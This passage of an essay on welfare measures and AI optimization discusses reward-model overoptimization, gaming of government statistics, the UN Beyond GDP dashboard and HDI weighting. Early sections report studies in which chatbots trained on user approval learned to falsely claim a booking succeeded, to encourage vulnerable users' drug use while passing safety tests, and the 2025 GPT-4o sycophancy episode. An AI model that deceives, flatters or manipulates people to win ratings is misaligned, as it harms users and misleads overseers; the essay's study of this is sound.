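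Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard, penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour, can fail. If one absurd answer scores a million points, a model that gives it once in 1,000 conversations gains an average of 1,000 points per conversation while behaving almost exactly as before. The two reward models they tested seemed to have thin-tailed scores, which is encouraging. However, the researchers think errors in practice probably depend on the true value, in which case their reassuring theorem doesn't apply.

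Gaming is more dangerous to a welfare survey than random sampling error. Sampling errors in averages over thousands of people are nearly normal, and a larger survey shrinks them. Gaming is more likely to produce errors with fat tails, since a chatbot that has learned to talk users into answering 10 may cause a very large error while ordinary versions cause almost none. A scale from 0 to 10 limits the damage, because a survey can't overstate a true 4 by more than 6 points. Estimates of the value of a statistical life and of quality-adjusted output have no such ceiling, and neither does average willingness to accept (WTA) unless researchers impose a cap.

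### Training chatbots on approval

AI companies have already optimized for a crude measure of welfare: whether users press a thumbs-up button. The models in the 2022 research on reward models were too weak to manipulate the people or systems that rated them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

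In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice. In a country of 50 million adults, 2 percent is a million people. If the chatbot made their lives worse but persuaded them to rate their life satisfaction two points higher, the national average would rise by only 0.04 points.

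The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment made manipulation easier than it might be in practice, because the researchers' background descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible. It shows what a model can learn from exploitable ratings, but it did not measure how many real users give such ratings.

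In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not work out how much the ratings alone contributed to the problem.

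Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the training, so a model that had learned to win undeserved approval would do well in both.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report what they call the first large-scale analysis of how real conversations with AI assistants might disempower people. They used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the chatbot would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.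 In some, the chatbot confirmed users' fears of persecution, and in others it wrote whole romantic messages for users to send.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, that they had acted against their own values or judgment. But it was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI system.

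They then tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts, they generated 32 answers and had the model pick the best. The share of disempowering answers changed little. So the preference model was a better guide than raw approval, but it didn't protect users either.

### What developers have changed since

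After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even if tests with users looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By August 2025, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they got what they came for. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which they might do because the chatbot was useful or because they had come to depend on it.

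Anthropic has trained its models directly against sycophancy. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations in which people wanted personal advice, and 25 percent of those about relationships. The company wrote artificial relationship problems in which users pushed back against Claude's advice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against its written principles. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were given the start of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic can't say how much the new exercises contributed. The grader's judgment is now a target too, and a model trained on it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

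Progress across the industry is less clear. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* reports a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers still rely heavily on short-term signals such as conversation ratings. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) gives a practical reason: companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals.

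### Governments and their own figures

Governments distort measures too, sometimes by misreporting them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares countries' reported growth with changes in how bright they looked at night in satellite images. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, an autocracy that grew by 4 percent a year would report 5.4 percent, and after twenty years its economy would look about 30 percent larger than it was.

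Night-time light also depends on what a country produces and how many homes have electricity, but Martínez found that these differences didn't explain the pattern. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker checks. Light is useful evidence partly because governments have had little reason to fake it. If lenders began to judge countries by it, a government could install brighter street lamps to inflate the measure.

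International organisations can also come under pressure. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and many governments worked to climb the ranking. The Bank ended the report in September 2021 after outside investigators found that staff had improperly changed data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition. Without the changes, China would have fallen from 78th place to 85th. The investigators linked the changes to China's data to pressure from the Bank's leadership, which was seeking member countries' support for a capital increase.

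### The cheapest way to raise each measure

The table compares the measures by how someone could raise them without helping anyone.

| Measure | Cheapest way to raise it | Who could do it | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | Overstate quality improvements | Statistics agencies, AI developers | Outside price collection; tests with unpublished questions |
| Consumer surplus from WTA | Remove the alternatives | Companies, ministries | Testing what users can do without the product |
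| Welfare growth from the value of a statistical life | Make people more afraid of dying | Media companies, AI systems with many users | Comparing the risks people perceive with the real ones |
| Life satisfaction | Lower people's expectations | Governments, AI companions | Telling people what they have missed, then asking again |
| Deprivation index | Give cheap items to people near the threshold | Ministries | Publishing results for several thresholds |
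| Human power score | Assume people can use options that they can't | The AI system that calculates the score | Testing a random sample of people |
| U-index | Sedate people | Health services, drug companies | Publishing average happiness and hours of sleep |

Each of these routes could be much easier than improving people's lives, so none of the measures would be safe as the only target of a capable optimizer. Some checks are much easier than others. Auditors can find out in an afternoon whether residents can contest a parking fine, but finding out whether an AI companion has lowered someone's hopes may require knowing what it has said to that person over years.

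### Keeping a measure away from the optimizer

One defence is to measure welfare without rewarding anyone for raising it. Ruan and colleagues suggest that falling scores for human flourishing could give early warning that AI systems are pursuing the wrong things. They also want flourishing to become a governing objective for AI systems, but only after trials and independent validation. A government that only monitors welfare scores gives up an easy way to motivate officials and has to find other grounds for its decisions.

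It is also hard to keep a measure from influencing decisions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on developing chatbots for commercial use, reports that models trained to predict users' approval were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, so training on approval would have rewarded flattery. The developers instead used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking possible answers. Ranking is a weaker form of optimization than training, but it still favours answers that the scores overrate. Even if the council in the earlier example kept its score out of training, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 versions would overstate its gain by about 1.8 standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed. If a national measure were published, voters and journalists would reward increases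 in it.

A second defence is to withhold some indicators from the optimizer and use them only for checking. If the council had a second measure with independent errors, the fat-tailed winner that scored over 60 on the first would average about zero on the second. This roughly doubles the cost of measurement. The defence also fails if both measures share the same errors, as OpenAI's training and user trials partly did. An AI companion that lowered people's hopes could raise their scores on every satisfaction question, including the withheld ones.

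Withheld indicators also become less reliable with repeated use. If a harmful chatbot has a 5 percent chance of passing a hidden test by luck, a developer who submits 20 harmful versions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Secrecy is a particular problem for governments, because citizens can't hold ministers to account with figures they can't see. An agency could instead publish a long list of possible indicators and choose a few at random after a policy has taken effect, although an AI system might learn to game the whole list.

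### Waiting, or taking the product away

Asking people again after several months would catch flattery whose appeal wears off and advice they come to regret. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people some time after Claude advises them. The main drawback is delay. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, or about one every ten weeks, so the results of a six-month follow-up would apply to a version that OpenAI had already replaced at least twice. Some participants also drop out, and they may be the ones the product harmed most.

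Companies that can't wait for long-term results tend to predict them from something they can measure sooner. Netflix's recommendation system, described in *GenRec* (2026), gives more weight to viewing that has been associated with good long-term outcomes in its records, because the outcomes are noisy and arrive late. This brings back the original problem, because the association may not hold once the system starts steering people toward such viewing. Waiting also doesn't help when people never discover a mistake. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed continued belief rather than regret.

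Randomly withdrawing a product, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section, doesn't require people to notice how the product has affected them. But a trial large enough to detect a small effect would cost millions of dollars, and a government would need a new one for each important product. Participants also lose a product that may be helping them.

A withdrawal trial, like a survey of willingness to accept (WTA), exaggerates a product's value if the alternatives have already gone. Researchers could restore an alternative for some participants, for example by reopening a staffed counter that a council has closed, but that would be expensive. They also can't randomly withdraw something that affects everyone at once, such as a low interest rate or a nationwide campaign of frightening stories.

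### Independent statistical offices

An independent office would make it harder for a government to invent figures, change the questions or survey only the districts where people are happiest. The office needs its own budget, access to tax and health records, and a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss. Ministers would have to give up control over when bad news comes out and accept figures that may lose them an election.

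Formal independence may not be enough to protect a measure from political pressure. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. *Doing Business* shows that a body outside the control of any one government can still give in to pressure from countries whose support it needs. Having several offices or universities run the same survey would make pressure less effective, but the surveys would cost more and compete for the same public money.

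Even an independent statistics office can only ensure that the figures are accurate, not that they still track welfare. If a ministry hands out radios because they are the cheapest way to reduce the deprivation index, the office will correctly report that more households have radios. It will also accurately record higher satisfaction among people whose AI companion has persuaded them to expect less from life.

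## One number or many, and whose welfare counts for more

Suppose an honest statistics office finds that over the past year people became more satisfied with their lives but also lonelier, and that incomes rose while the air got dirtier. Someone still has to decide whether the country is better off. If the office combines the results into a single number, it makes that decision when it chooses how much weight to give each result. Ministers can then compare one year or one budget with another, and an optimizer has something to maximize. If the office publishes the results side by side, as a dashboard, everyone can see that loneliness rose. But readers have to weigh it against the other results themselves, and a minister can quote whichever figure looks best.

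The office also has to decide how to add up different people's welfare. A total in dollars gives the most weight to those with the most dollars, and automation could leave a small group with nearly all the money.

### Thirty-one indicators

*Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard of indicators to publish alongside GDP. The 14-member High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wrote the report for the UN Secretary-General at the request of member states. Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data.

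| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Buildings and machines, natural assets, trust in other people |

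Seven of the 31 measures depend on what people feel or whom they trust. They cover life satisfaction, loneliness, feeling safe after dark, feeling discriminated against, satisfaction with public services, trust in other people and confidence in the civil service.

The group thinks it would be "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone, since AI could bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time. It expects AI to affect every part of the dashboard. Yet none of the 31 indicators measures the value of free digital services, and the closest to a measure of AI is the share of young people and adults with computing skills, for which about half of countries have data. The dashboard would still pick up some of AI's effects indirectly. If GDP grew quickly while firms mostly built data centres for one another, readers could see household disposable income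 lagging behind GDP.

The dashboard also includes the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. A fall could mean that robots now do the cleaning or that elderly parents are no longer looked after, so the figure is hard to interpret without a fuller time diary. Only 46 percent of countries have the data, and they collect it once every five years on average. A country that ran its survey in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, might not run another until 2027.

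The group also wanted a headline number, because a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off when one indicator improves and another gets worse. Its members could not agree on one, so they published two illustrative versions. The simpler version starts with household disposable income per person, then raises it for countries that are more equal than a fixed benchmark and lowers it for those that are less equal. The broader version also lowers the result for shortfalls in areas such as health and air quality, weighted by how much people care about each. Researchers have already estimated the weight for life expectancy, but not for some of the other components.

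Governments haven't agreed on how many numbers to use either. Member states began talks in May 2026. By September, according to the United Nations (2026), they were still divided between no headline number, a few, and a single index. The talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, who plan consultations and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Such resolutions generally don't bind governments, but some countries have already started work on indicators. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and Britain tracks 59 of its own.

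### The prices inside the Human Development Index

The best-known single number is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. UNDP converts health, education and income to scales from 0 to 1:

health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65

education = average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (adults' average years of schooling ÷ 15)

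income = ln(income per head ÷ 100) ÷ ln(750)

Income is in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. UNDP caps each scale at 1, which income reaches at $75,000 per head. The index is then

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Until 2010 UNDP used an ordinary average. A country that scored 0.9 on health and income but 0.05 on education would have an HDI of 0.62 by the old method and 0.34 by the new one. Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a government to make up for neglecting one area with high scores in the others.

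The HDI gives its three parts equal weight, but its formula implies exchange rates between them that vary by country. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $2,000 per head, one more year of life expectancy raises the index as much as an extra $156 of yearly income per head. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $60,000, the same year is worth about $6,750, or 43 times as much. An AI system that managed the poorer country's budget and aimed to raise its HDI would therefore give up a year of life expectancy for an extra $160 of yearly income per head. Probably no one at UNDP would defend that trade. The expert group calls equal weights of this kind "essentially arbitrary".

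The HDI can also rise without the improvement it is meant to measure. UNDP calculates expected years of schooling from enrolment, so abolishing school fees, as Sierra Leone did, can raise the education score even if pupils learn no more than before.

### France and the United States

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, derive their weights from economic theory instead. They imagine a person who will live her whole life as a random resident of some country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor, or whether she will die young. They then calculate what share of an American's consumption would make her indifferent between living in the United States and living in, say, France. In a simplified version of their formula,

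lifetime utility = life expectancy × (5 + ln c + v − ½σ²)

Here c is consumption per head as a share of the American level in 2007, v is the burden of working (zero if nobody works, and more negative as hours rise), and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The 5 represents the value of being alive. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the rest of a 40-year-old American's life would be worth $6 million, in line with research on the value of a statistical life.

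The table starts from France's GDP per head, with the United States at 100, and makes one adjustment at a time. The inequality rows give the standard deviations of the logarithm of consumption and of hours worked.

| | France | United States | France's score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 67.2 | 100 | 67.2 |
| Share of income consumed | 79.0% | 89.7% | 57.7 |
| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | 67.4 |
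| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | 73.2 |
| Inequality of consumption | 0.42 | 0.54 | 81.1 |
| Inequality of hours worked | 747 | 1,091 | 91.8 |

Americans were nearly 50 percent better off than the French by GDP per head, but 9 percent better off on this index. Across the 13 countries with detailed data, the index correlates at 0.98 with GDP per head, so GDP is a good guide to which countries are rich and which are poor. The typical gap between the two measures is still about 35 percent.

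Readers who disagree with one of the adjustments can change it. Without the credit for longer lives, for example, France would score 78.6. But the formula can produce surprising results even though its assumptions are explicit. A life expectancy of 50 lowers Malawi's score by 32 percent, while a life expectancy of 61 lowers South Africa's by 43 percent. Malawians lose more years, but each lost year lowers the score by less because they would have been poorer during it. Jones and Klenow also calculate a version that values those years at American living standards, which puts the poorest countries much further behind.

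The index also assumes that time without paid work is either leisure or useful work at home. If machines did all paid work and Americans consumed as much as before, its formula would raise the American score by about half, even if people hated having nothing to do. The index leaves out political freedom, public safety and the natural environment as well.

### When dollars vote

GDP and consumer surplus give every dollar equal weight, so in the town that paid for translations, the rich collector's $9 wine catalogue came ahead of the poor patient's $2 hospital letter. Jones and Klenow instead give every person equal weight.

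Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income does a person the same amount of good. An extra dollar is then worth ten times as much to someone with $10,000 as to someone with $100,000. (For a gain of $1,000 the exact ratio is 9.6, because the poorer person is already a little richer by the time she gets the last of it.)

The choice between weighting every dollar equally and weighting every person equally matters more as incomes become more unequal. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 residents live on wages of $40,000 and the other ten own businesses that bring them $140,000 each. Automation then halves the workers' incomes and raises the owners' to $820,000 each.

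| Way of adding up incomes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $50,000 | $100,000 | +100% |
| Average income × (1 − Gini index) | $41,000 | $28,000 | −32% |
| Equal income that would give the same average log utility | $45,300 | $29,000 | −36% |
| Income of the poorest resident | $40,000 | $20,000 | −50% |

The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. If health and schooling stayed the same, the town's HDI would rise by 2 percent, because the HDI uses average income.

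The change would also affect what gets built. Suppose each worker would pay 1 percent of her income for a clinic, and each owner would pay 1 percent of his for a marina. Before automation, the workers would pay a total of $36,000 for the clinic and the owners $14,000 for the marina. Afterwards, the workers would pay $18,000 and the owners $82,000, although nobody wants either project more or less than before. An AI system that chose projects by willingness to pay would switch from the clinic to the marina without any change in its instructions.

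So far the shift from wages to other income has been much smaller. *GAGI* cites official figures showing that labour's share of income in the US business sector fell from 63.3 percent in 2000 to 59.1 percent in 2022.

### Three ways to count people more equally

Governments can correct for income with equity weights, which multiply each person's gains by

(typical income ÷ the person's income)^η

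With an η (eta) of 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, and an η of 1 matches logarithmic utility. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, suggests 1.3. At that value, a pound is worth about 20 times as much to someone with £10,000 as to someone with £100,000. In 2023 the White House budget office let US agencies use weights based on an η of 1.4, but President Trump ordered that guidance withdrawn in January 2025. If the patient has a tenth of the collector's income, her letter counts for more than his catalogue at any η above about 0.65.

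Many economists would rather maximize dollars and redistribute through taxes. If the collector gets his catalogue and pays $3 in tax, which the government gives to the patient, he is $6 better off and she has $3 instead of a letter worth $2 to her. Both prefer this to a rule that gives her the letter and him nothing. Equity weights can also justify waste. With an η of 1, taking $9 from the collector counts as progress even if only $1 of it reaches the patient. These are good reasons to prefer cash transfers when governments make them. But the patient gains nothing if the government doesn't make the transfer, and a government that relies on wage taxes would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

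The US government already departs from willingness to pay when lives are at stake. The Department of Transportation uses the same value of a statistical life for everyone, although poorer people would typically pay less to avoid the same risk.

Another remedy is to adjust a national total for inequality. *GAGI* proposes

GAGI = (1 − Gini index) × GDP per head ÷ consumer prices

with each country's result divided by its own level in 2010. Multiplying by 1 minus the Gini index amounts to weighting people by their place in the income ranking. A dollar counts nearly double for the poorest person, once for the person in the middle and almost nothing for the richest. These weights stay the same whether the richest person has ten times the poorest person's income or ten thousand times.

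In all seven G7 countries, GAGI has grown more slowly than GDP per head since 2010, and the gap widened after 2022. Much of this gap probably comes from adjusting for inflation twice, although the proposal presents it as a sign that growth is failing to reach households. The formula takes GDP figures that are already adjusted for inflation and divides them by consumer prices. In a country with 2 percent annual inflation, no real growth and no change in inequality, GAGI would fall by 24 percent between 2010 and 2024 even though nobody was worse off.

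For the United States, the reported rise in the Gini index from 0.400 to 0.418 lowers GAGI by 3 percent. Dividing by consumer prices, which rose about 44 percent over the same period, lowers it by about 30 percent. The proposal's reason for this step is that households buy different things from what their country produces. That would be a reason to divide GDP at current prices by consumer prices, a check that the proposal recommends but doesn't yet include.

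GAGI has a second weakness that automation would make worse. GDP includes profits that companies keep, but statisticians usually estimate the Gini index from household surveys. If AI companies reinvested all their profits in data centres, GAGI could rise without any household receiving a dollar more. The expert group's simpler headline number avoids this problem because it starts from household disposable income.

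Life satisfaction surveys are a third remedy, since each person gives one answer however rich they are. If the town's 90 workers each lost half a point and the ten owners each gained half a point, the average would fall by 0.4. But a survey average gives no priority to miserable people. Raising someone from 8 to 9 counts as much as raising someone from 2 to 3, so an optimizer would help whoever was easiest to please. People who use the whole scale also have more influence over the average than people whose answers stay close to 6.

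### Telling an AI system what to trade for what

A minister with a dashboard can weigh loneliness against income case by case, defend her choice in parliament and later change her mind, but a software agent that compares a million budgets needs a rule for doing so in advance. Without weights, it can rank one budget above another only if the first does at least as well on all 31 indicators. If each indicator were equally likely to favour either budget, independently of the others, the agent could rank only about one pair in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so it could rank more pairs, but most serious choices would still involve a conflict between indicators.

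A developer who needs the agent to work will therefore supply weights, perhaps without thinking of them as moral judgments. The easiest method is to put all the indicators on the same scale and average them. Current well-being would then get 45 percent of the weight, only because the expert group chose 14 indicators for it. The share of rural people living within two kilometres of an all-season road would count as much as life satisfaction.

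Fixed weights also have the same limitation as prices, which is that they suit small changes. An agent that always exchanged loneliness for income at the same rate could let loneliness rise indefinitely as long as incomes kept growing. Its instructions would need minimum levels for some indicators, or weights that grow as a problem gets worse. (The formula for human power in an earlier section does something similar with its inequality parameter.)

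A legislature could also give the agent a range of weights and let it act alone only when every weight in the range favours the same option. If the range for η were 0.5 to 1.5, the agent would have to refer the choice between the catalogue and the letter to a person, because 0.5 favours the catalogue and 1.5 favours the letter. If the patient could pay $4 instead of $2, every weight in the range would favour the letter and the agent could act alone. A wide range would send officials many cases, but only those where the disagreement about weights changes the answer.

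### Who has the standing to choose

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes several ways to choose weights. Experts or public consultations can set them openly, though the results depend on how the questions are framed and who takes part. Researchers can also estimate them from people's own survey answers. If doubling a person's income raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points and loneliness lowers it by 0.6, then escaping loneliness is worth two doublings of income. This method can show how people trade one part of their own lives against another, but not how much one person's gain should count against someone else's loss, because that isn't a fact about either person's preferences.

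For an agent that works for a government, an elected legislature has the best claim to decide. It already sets tax rates and benefits, which also involve judgments about what a dollar is worth to different people, and voters can remove its members. The ministry that the agent scores has an interest in the result, and the company that built the agent has no public mandate.

A legislature answers only to its own voters. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone who lives on $1,000 a year as to someone who lives on $50,000, so an agent that counted everyone equally might send much of a rich country's budget abroad. Most voters would probably object, and their representatives would tell the agent to give foreigners less weight or none. People who haven't been born yet have no vote either. An AI company with users in a hundred countries has no single legislature to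 ask, and the UN talks concern how governments measure progress, not how a private assistant should weigh a Norwegian's interests against a Romanian's.

The expert group also argues that concentrated wealth has already become concentrated political power. If automation moves more income from workers to owners, owners will have more influence over the weights and more to lose from weights that favour the poor. A country that wants its AI systems to count people equally could probably write that into law more easily while most voters still earn wages.
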